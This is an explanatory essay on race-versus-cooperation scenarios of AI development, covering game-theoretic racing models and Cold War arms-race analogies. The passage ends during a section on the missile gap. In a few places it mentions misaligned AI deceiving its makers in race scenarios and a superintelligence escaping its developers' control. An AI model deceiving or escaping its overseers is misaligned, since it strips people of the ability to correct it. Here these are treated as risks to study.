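# Race or cooperation: how scenarios of AI's future are divided, and whether the division holds

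## What does it mean to divide AI futures into race and cooperation?

Many written scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on whether the companies and governments building it race one another or cooperate and slow down. In a race scenario, fear of a rival drives each side to move faster and take risks it would otherwise refuse. In a cooperation scenario, the rivals agree on limits and use the time they gain to make their systems safe. *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario from 2025, has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, includes cooperation between nations as one of six factors that distinguish its scenarios.

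In 2026 the question also became a matter of company policy. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of rival companies soon backed him, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). But no company can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios.

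### Scenarios, axes and branch points

A scenario is a story about one way the future could go, detailed enough for a reader to work out what it would mean to live or govern in it. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. A typical forecasting model extends past trends, as the Government Office for Science explains in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), its manual for civil servants. The user can raise or lower an assumption such as economic growth to get high, middle and low results. But the model's description of how the system works stays fixed and goes out of date over long periods, whereas scenario writers let the system itself change.

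A scenario may be unlikely, according to OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, whereas other methods based on expert judgement aim at a likely outcome. Some people who build sets of contrasting scenarios for comparison refuse to assign probabilities at all. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that finished a set of AI scenarios in April 2025, considered assigning them but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to study the decisions that lead to each future. Presenting a race ending and a cooperation ending side by side therefore does not mean that they are equally likely.

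Scenario builders choose axes to keep the stories in a set distinct. An axis is an uncertain factor that runs between two extremes, and neither extreme has to be the good one. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* gives an example with two axes, whether nations are open or closed and whether Britain leads or follows in innovation. Crossing them produces a grid of four worlds that a minister can understand quickly.

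But each axis with two ends doubles the number of combinations, so five axes give 32. The Government Office for Science had that many in 2023, and its experts cut them to five stories by elimination and voting. The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no factors and reduced the 512 combinations to about ten. A single dividing question gives only two stories, so none have to be discarded. The two contrast sharply, people remember them, and a politician can see a choice in them.

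Race and cooperation scenarios also differ in other ways. If the AI deceives its makers in the race ending and serves them faithfully in the cooperative one, the reader cannot tell whether the race caused the deception or it would have happened anyway. The Centre for Future Generations was open about tying a race to another factor. It excluded every combination in which the United States and China enter an arms race without AI that can automate AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a security priority. That is defensible, but it means every race in its scenarios comes with very fast progress.

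A branch point is the moment in a scenario when one decision or event determines which ending the story moves toward. In two of the think tank's storylines, Arms Race and Diplomacy, the automation of AI research proceeds identically until 2027. Then, in Arms Race, a state-backed project to train a new system brings a leap, while in Diplomacy, an incident called the Nova Breach checks progress. An axis only describes a condition the world might be in. A writer who turns it into a branch point adds a causal claim that events could have gone either way at that moment and that a particular decision or event determined the outcome.

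### The actors and what they compete over

Few companies develop frontier AI, the most capable systems that exist at a given time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Both countries' governments are also involved. Successive US administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to keep advanced technology from strategic competitors, and China has launched similar measures, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND. One target of such policy is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres.

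The race is usually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Abraham and colleagues define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks. Sometimes it is to build superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Both raise the problem of alignment, the degree to which an AI system has the goals its developers intended. A misaligned system has other goals, and if it were also superintelligent, its developers might be unable to correct it.

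The size of one side's lead matters for all of this. A lead is the time a follower would need, at its present speed, to reach the leader's present level. The Centre for Future Generations calls a lead of less than a year narrow. If a Chinese company will need eight months to match what an American company has today, the American lead is eight months. The American company could spend six of those months on safety work and still be two months ahead, as long as the Chinese company doesn't speed up or steal the American company's models.

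### Slowing down without cooperating, and the reverse

A race differs from ordinary rivalry in that each side speeds up, or accepts more risk, because it fears that another will finish first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a race needs a finishing line, which competition over gross domestic product lacks. For AI, they take that line to be a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority great enough to dominate everyone else. On their strict definition, a country is racing only if its main motive for what it does at the frontier is to get there first. They concluded in 2025 that no such race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between leading companies and countries.

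Cooperation is a formal or tacit agreement between rivals to limit or coordinate what they do. A slowdown is a deliberate cut in the pace of development. Scenario writers often pair the two, but they need not go together.

Suppose that two countries, Arvon and Belmark, each have one large AI company. After an accident, Arvon's parliament forbids its company to train a bigger model for a year. It asks nothing of Belmark, whose company carries on, so Arvon has slowed down without any cooperation. Now suppose instead that the two governments want new medicines sooner, and sign a treaty to pool their chips, share their research and build one enormous data centre. Their cooperation brings powerful AI earlier than either could have managed alone. The treaty would slow development only if it also limited what the data centre may train.

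Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), treats slowing down and international coordination as separate ideas. He hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until shared safety standards exist, and he also thinks governments should make international coordination a top priority. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a case similar to Arvon's unilateral pause, in which the leading state fears catastrophe and stops, while the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and races on. In the Centre for Future Generations' set, by contrast, the only factor that stands for international agreement is a binding framework restricting the most powerful models, so the set doesn't allow for an agreement to speed up development.

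### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, supplies both the standard argument for expecting a race and the standard reply to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the payoffs, as someone who favours racing sees them, for two states, A and B, that each decide whether to race or hold back. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

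| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who are questioned separately and each do best by betraying the other. A promise to hold back isn't enough, because each side gains by breaking it. Something has to change the payoffs, such as inspections backed by penalties. People who believe the United States must win the race reason this way, and they are right if their premises hold. If the winner can dominate the loser and nobody can hold the rival to its word, a country that holds back lets its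 rival win.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premise about dominance and draw the opposite conclusion from it. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own maker's survival if it escaped control. A rival who saw it coming might attack before it was ready. And the few people in charge of it could overturn democracy at home. Winning alone then loses most of its appeal, and the payoffs change:

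| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A does best to hold back too (a payoff of 10 rather than 2). If B races, A does best to race (1 rather than 0). This game is called the stag hunt, after a story in which hunters who stay together bring down a stag. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, and one who waits for the stag alone goes hungry. Katzke and Futerman call it the trust dilemma. It has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone: both hold back, or both race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to race.

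How much A must trust B before holding back makes sense depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. If we take these numbers literally, holding back is worth 10*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/9. If joint restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, *p* must be greater than 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for A whatever the value of *p*.

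Mistrust can start a race that neither side wants. Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If the government considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control, it will build the superintelligence.

Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on whether winning alone beats mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of winning alone from 4 to 3, partly because a rival could steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centres, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That doesn't quite follow, because mutual restraint is also worth 3, so racing is still never the worse choice. A true stag hunt requires some extra benefit from cooperation, for which they also argue. *Equilibrium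 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. All these payoffs are judgements about how large the prize is and how bad a disaster would be, not measurements, and a reader who disagrees can change the numbers.

### Four assumptions inside the division

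Dividing AI futures into race and cooperation usually involves four assumptions, each open to doubt: that there is one race, that the prize is the most capable system, that safety requires cooperation, and that cooperation ends well.

The tables have one player per country. Abraham and colleagues also model each country as one player, with its government guiding companies, but they describe several overlapping races among states, companies and researchers, each with its own incentives. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking companies and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. That may be true, but companies worry about customers and capital while states worry about security, and an agreement between two companies in San Francisco would not bind anyone in Beijing.

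It is also unclear whether whoever builds the best system gains the most. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman limit their argument to superintelligence. They allow that with AGI, a state might gain its advantage through diffusion, the spread of the technology across its economy, rather than by leading in development. A country that came second in development could then lose little.

The case that safety needs cooperation is stronger. Competition pulls people and money away from safety research, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that discovering a system is dangerous is of little use if competitive pressure keeps its developer from stopping work on it. Still, a developer far enough ahead might be able to stop without others' agreement. The Centre for Future Generations says a lead of at least a year could provide time for alignment work.

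In a game-theoretic model, cooperation ends well because the modeller assigns the highest joint payoff to the outcome where both sides hold back. But agreements can fail. In Unstable Pause, one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy storyline, competition drives the parties back to building larger systems. According to Fudenberg and Koh, critics of the 2026 calls for a slower pace warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. Even an agreement that solved alignment would leave two of the dangers on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list: a small group could use an obedient AI to seize power, or people could gradually hand over decisions to such systems until they controlled little.

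## What do formal models say about racing and safety?

In the payoff tables above, each side either races or holds back. A real developer also decides how careful to be while it races, and in formal models, more safety usually means less speed. Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

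### Racing to the precipice

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team that wins at safety 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

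In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds someone else winning safely. At enmity 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, while at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They left out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

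They worked out the Nash equilibrium under three conditions: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. The first is the easiest to follow. If *n* teams all choose safety *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the reduction also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with µ, because cutting safety affects the outcome less when large differences in capability decide the race.

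The table gives the formulas for all three conditions. *x* is a team's own capability, *D* is the gap between the best team and the second best, and safety can't exceed 1. The last two columns show the risk calculated from the paper's formulas when enmity is 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Safety level | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | µ/(*en*) | 0% | 60% |
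| Only its own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's | *D*/*e* (for the winner) | 42% | 67% |

The model assumes that a winner who takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so its percentages are high and aren't forecasts. The comparisons between cells are more useful. The risk is higher with five teams than with two in every row, and with two teams it rises as the teams know more. Knowing that a rival is just behind lets a team tell whether cutting corners would help it.

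Both patterns have exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. Open information can also be safer than private information. With two teams, enmity 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42% if both teams know both capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

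Lower enmity reduces the risk under all three conditions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging, which would also leave fewer teams in the race.

### Two teams in full view

With two teams and open information, it is possible to see exactly how a gap in capability turns into safety. Say the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower is behind by *D*, so to win it must choose a safety level just below *s* − *D*. It would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*, and since it values success at 1, that is also its payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. The follower stays behind as long as

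*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, or *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level to the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*, which matches the formula in the paper.

At a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. The follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it has no reason to overtake. At enmity 1, the follower gains nothing from the leader's success, so it drops all its precautions. The leader must then give up most of its own to stay in front, and its safety falls to 0.2.

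A large enough gap between leader and follower gives full safety without any agreement, because the follower would have to take so much risk to overtake that it prefers to lose. The gap needed is 0.5 at enmity 0.5 and 1 at enmity 1. With no gap, there is no safety at any enmity above zero.

The gap *D* is measured in the same units as the cost of safety, so converting a lead in months to *D* requires knowing how many months full safety would take. If full safety took twelve months, an eight-month lead would be a gap of about 0.67. That would be enough for full safety at enmity 0.5, but at enmity 1 the leader would still run a 33% risk.

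### Luck, and followers who gamble

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the weaker state some chance of winning. They use "decisiveness" to mean how reliably the higher score wins. As decisiveness rises without limit, their results converge on those of the earlier model, including the leader's *D*/*e*. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so states rarely do it.

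Luck can also reverse the earlier finding about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. With open information, the danger comes from close races, and even a little luck makes close rivals much less willing to give up safety for a small lead. With private information, the danger comes from states that know they are weak, and their choices change more gradually as luck increases. Whether rivals should share their progress therefore depends partly on how predictable AI research is. If more compute reliably produced a better system, secrecy could be the safer policy.

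Their historical evidence for decisiveness includes the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published key results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, American scientists began concealing their results and their government spent far more. That fits the model, but secrecy and spending are only indirect signs of how much safety a state has given up.

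*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait and learn more. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy without risk. Higher enmity never makes this race safer, but a gap in knowledge can make it safer or more dangerous. If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too far behind to have much chance of success, the follower waits, and the race is safer than if the two were level. If enmity is high and the follower's cruder version has a decent chance of working, the follower deploys it despite the risk, and the leader may deploy early to pre-empt it. The world then becomes safer if the follower catches up, because it could get the same performance from a technology it understands better.

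This complicates the case for a big lead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the follower can't profitably overtake a leader who has chosen the right safety level, but in this model a follower with a worse system can still win by using it first.

Stafford and colleagues also found that better safety technology can increase the danger. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version has a little over a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, so both states can settle on avoiding it. If researchers cut that chance to just under 17%, both states use it at every stage, and the overall risk goes up. Safety work is certain to reduce the overall risk only when the states would have used the dangerous version anyway.

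An experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), supports the idea that followers gamble. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. Playing a game is very different from running a government or a company, but the result suggests that appetite for risk isn't the only reason people cut corners.

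*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain that might prevent the gamble. The follower gives up one dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. The pact is self-enforcing because each side does better by keeping it. But when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between leader and follower is moderate.

### When unsafe play spreads

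*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that earn more instead of calculating an equilibrium. In its model, a developer can always work safely, always work unsafely, or start safely and then copy its rival's last move. Unsafe work is *v* times as fast as safe work but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out the developer's gains.

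The main result is easy to derive when the prize is close and much larger than any income earned along the way. Two safe developers share the prize, and each one's share per unit of time can be set to 1. Two unsafe developers finish *v* times sooner and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*, so each gets *v*(1 − *p*) on average. Both developers therefore do better when both work safely than when neither does if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*v*.

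An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 2*v*(1 − *p*), and leaves the safe one with nothing. Against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safe work therefore has the higher expected payoff only if 1 > 3*v*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*). Safe work spreads through the population only above this second threshold.

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers would all do better to work safely, but unsafe work spreads, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they work safely without regulation. Below 33%, they do better as a group by taking the risk, so a rule requiring safe work makes them worse off. Safe strategies do much better when the prize is far away, because the income from each step then matters more than finishing first.

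The finding that regulation can hurt deserves some caution, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. That average leaves out bystanders who have no claim to the prize but could die in the disaster. In the basic version of the model, a setback harms only the developer who took the risk, but the result still holds if the racers share the damage.

### Companies that watch and respond

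Several models from 2026 deal with companies that might slow down without a government making them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms continually chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and sees what the other has done. Safety advances at a fixed rate *g* less than 1. Whenever the leading firm's system is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's progress shrinks them at the smaller rate β.

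If the risk per unit of time is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on how that risk compares with two values. The firms' profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) when both race than when both keep pace with safety. If the risk is lower than this, lasting restraint isn't an equilibrium. A firm whose rival will race no matter what gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α by slowing down, so it benefits from slowing down only if the risk is higher than that. Between the two values, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

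With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Restraint becomes easier to sustain, because a firm that moves only as fast as safety research gives up less growth.

In the middle range, restraint can fail if firms can hide their internal systems until release. A firm can then race for a while before its rival notices, and if the delay is too long, cheating becomes worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress. More information makes this race safer, but it usually made the race in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model more dangerous. The difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, while the teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once.

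*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a firm that stops can't start again. If firms can observe each other's progress only poorly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm has little trust that the other is rational, this happens in every equilibrium.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models how the number of competitors affects safety. When more firms divide a fixed pool of industry resources, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety, which agrees with the comparison of two teams with five. The model therefore gives some support to mergers, which competition authorities normally distrust. It also finds that above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though its expected value to them is negative.

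Rivalry isn't the only reason to hurry, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into the contest itself, the danger that a developer imposes on others, and impatience, which a developer would have even without rivals.

### The dispute over which game it is

The usual argument for racing is that if we don't build advanced AI, our rivals will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, disputes this argument and invites readers to enter their own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman had already made a more detailed case against the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*.

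They argue that a superintelligence would give its first owner military dominance only if it improved too abruptly for rivals to build their own and also undermined nuclear deterrence. Losing control is most likely when improvement is that abrupt, because methods that kept weaker systems in check might fail, with hardly any time to invent new ones. The threat to deterrence might also lead a nuclear-armed rival to strike first, at data centres and chip factories.

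The type of game also determines how reliably each side must be able to verify that others are keeping an agreement. In a stag hunt, inspections need only keep each side's trust above the threshold worked out earlier, so Katzke and Futerman think imperfect inspections could be enough. They expect a superintelligence project to be fairly easy to inspect because it would need the largest data centres and would stand apart from most civilian AI. They concede this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

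A change in the risk of disaster can turn one game into the other. A state might value a safe win at 1, mutual restraint at 0.9 and a disaster at 0, and be certain to win if it races alone. If racing carries a 5% risk of disaster, racing alone is worth 0.95, so the state would break an agreement. At a 20% risk, it is worth 0.8, so the state would keep the agreement as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. People who disagree only about this risk can therefore reach opposite conclusions about policy.

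Roussel and colleagues calculate which game results from which beliefs. Two states choose whether to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure drawn from surveys of experts. Let victory be worth 1, total defeat 0 and catastrophe −*C*. If the states are level and research is fairly predictable, their formulas give three ranges:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
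- Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If uncertainty about the technology doubles, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to win.

If one state leads by a capability gap of 0.2, uncertainty returns to its lower level, and *C* is 2, only the leader pauses. This is the lopsided case mentioned earlier, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. By their formulas, the follower then wins about 38% of the time, so the leader's caution gives only partial protection.

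Allowing a catastrophe to be worse than total defeat is a smaller departure from the 2013 model than Roussel and colleagues suggest. If the winner takes all, rescaling the payoffs turns a catastrophe penalty of *C* into an enmity of 1/(1 + *C*), so *C* = 2 is the same as enmity 1/3. The differences between the models come from luck and from giving states only two options. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, but their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024, none of which shows how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat by a rival.

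For companies, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, regard safety as a collective action problem, in which each would prefer everyone to be careful but may not be careful alone. They list five conditions that favour cooperation, and a two-player table can express all of them. If *p* is the probability that the other company holds back, holding back is the better choice when

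*p* × (joint restraint − racing alone) > (1 − *p*) × (joint racing − restraint alone),

where each phrase in brackets stands for the company's payoff from that outcome. Cooperation becomes easier when joint restraint brings large gains, when racing alone brings little advantage, when a company that holds back alone loses little, and when all companies lose heavily if they all race. The fifth condition, trust, is a high *p*.

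Customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker in AI, partly because customers can't judge how safe a complex system is. They recommend joint safety research, more outside oversight and rewards for meeting safety standards. These measures could change the payoffs as well as build trust.

### What the models assume

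The players in these models are mostly interchangeable. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and draw every capability from the same range. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI as a symmetric contest between two players, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be racing too. Roussel and colleagues point out that a government is made up of competing people. An American president facing an election may prefer a policy that brings benefits within four years to one that is better for the country over twenty.

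Most of the models also have one finish line. Askell and colleagues doubt that there is one, since companies may compete to stay ahead indefinitely. They also question the advantage of being first, because a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms still race when the risk is low, even without a finish line. A loser might also keep going and build its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined a version in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, and found that states then choose less safety, because each state's caution slows only itself but benefits both.

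The last assumption is that safety directly reduces speed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each point of safety lowers a team's score by exactly one point. Some safety work may lower it by less, for instance if it makes a product more reliable and customers are willing to pay for that. If a point of safety lowers the score by only *k* points, then by the argument for two teams, the leader's safety level is *D*/(*ke*), up to the maximum of 1. At a gap of 0.2 and enmity 0.5, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

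## How well does the Cold War arms race fit AI?

People often compare competition over AI to the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those who make the comparison can draw on a theory of why rivals keep arming when both would prefer to be safe, and on eighty years of attempts to stop them.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how countries that want only safety can end up in an arms race. No world government protects them, so each has to protect itself, and much of what makes one country safer makes others less safe. If one country builds missiles to deter an attack, its rival sees a threat to its own cities and builds more missiles in response. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) explains that this spiral can occur even when the two countries' goals are compatible.

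Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether a country can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and the preparations look alike, and mildest when defence is easier and looks different, as with a fortress, which can't be used to invade. He also listed conditions for cooperation between states, which Askell and colleagues later applied to AI companies.

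Defence and offence are hard to tell apart with AI. From outside, a data centre looks the same whether its owners are training a model to design medicines or to plan cyberattacks, and one model might do both. It is less clear whether AI favours attack. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them, so the advantage may go to whoever uses it first.

### Richardson's equations

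Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described the spiral mathematically. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations for two countries with arms levels *x* and *y*:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand side of each equation is the speed at which a country's arms grow. The constants *k* and *l* measure how strongly a country reacts to its rival's stock, while *a* and *b*, which Richardson called fatigue, measure how much the burden of its own stock slows or reverses that growth. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances that would make a country arm even if its rival had no arms.

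If the two sides are identical, each side's arms grow by (*k* − *a*)*x* + *g* per year. Suppose both start with 20 units of arms and a grievance of 10. Each side's arms at first fall by 10 a year if reaction is 1 and restraint is 2 (20 − 40 + 10 = −10), and rise by 30 a year if reaction is 2 and restraint is 1 (40 − 20 + 10 = 30).

| Arms of each side | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
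|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction 1, restraint 2 | 20 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Reaction 2, restraint 1 | 20 | 71.5 | 211.7 | 592.6 |

In the top row, arms levels settle at 10, where reaction and grievance balance restraint. In the bottom row, they grow without limit. If the countries differ, the race is stable when *ab* is greater than *kl*.

Goodwill can replace grievance, which makes the constant negative. With reaction 2, restraint 1 and a constant of −10, two countries will disarm if they start with 8 units each and race if they start with 12. As in the stag hunt, either outcome is possible for the same two countries.

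The evidence for Richardson's arms race model is thin. He tested it on the military spending of the two European alliances, which grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, but he noted that other wars had no arms race before them. He also said the equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". India and Pakistan fitted the model fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

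Smith also points out that exponential growth doesn't prove that two sides are reacting to each other, because pressures inside each country can produce the same curve. An AI company that reinvests its profits in chips can grow exponentially without any rival, so a steep rise in compute is weak evidence of a race. Richardson also treated a country's own arsenal only as a burden, whereas AI earns money and can speed up AI research. If those benefits outweighed the burden, the sign of *a* would flip, and growth would be exponential even if neither side reacted to the other.

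### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to prevent a nuclear arms race began when only one country had the bomb. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, told a new United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He then presented a plan for international control of atomic energy.

Baruch's plan was a tougher version of one by a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Oppenheimer's group wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the agreement collapsed. Baruch left mining and refining to private industry and added swift punishments that no country could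 veto. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions in effect vetoed it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

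Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would probably have failed even with better diplomacy. One obstacle was the order of its steps. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that it made the Soviet Union give up its only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies, before the United States had committed itself. Inspection was another obstacle, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. There was also little will to agree. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last. One US war plan assumed that it would probably continue until 1956.

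This is a single case, and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. But the obstacles would apply to AI too, though perhaps less severely. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a fair exchange might have been easier between equals. In 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs, whereas several American and Chinese companies already build advanced AI. Inspecting a data centre could still reveal trade secrets or help an enemy target it.

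### The missile gap

After underestimating the Soviet bomb programme in the 1940s, American officials overestimated Soviet missiles a decade later. In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 of its Atlas missiles by 1961. Politicians and the press began to warn of a "missile gap".

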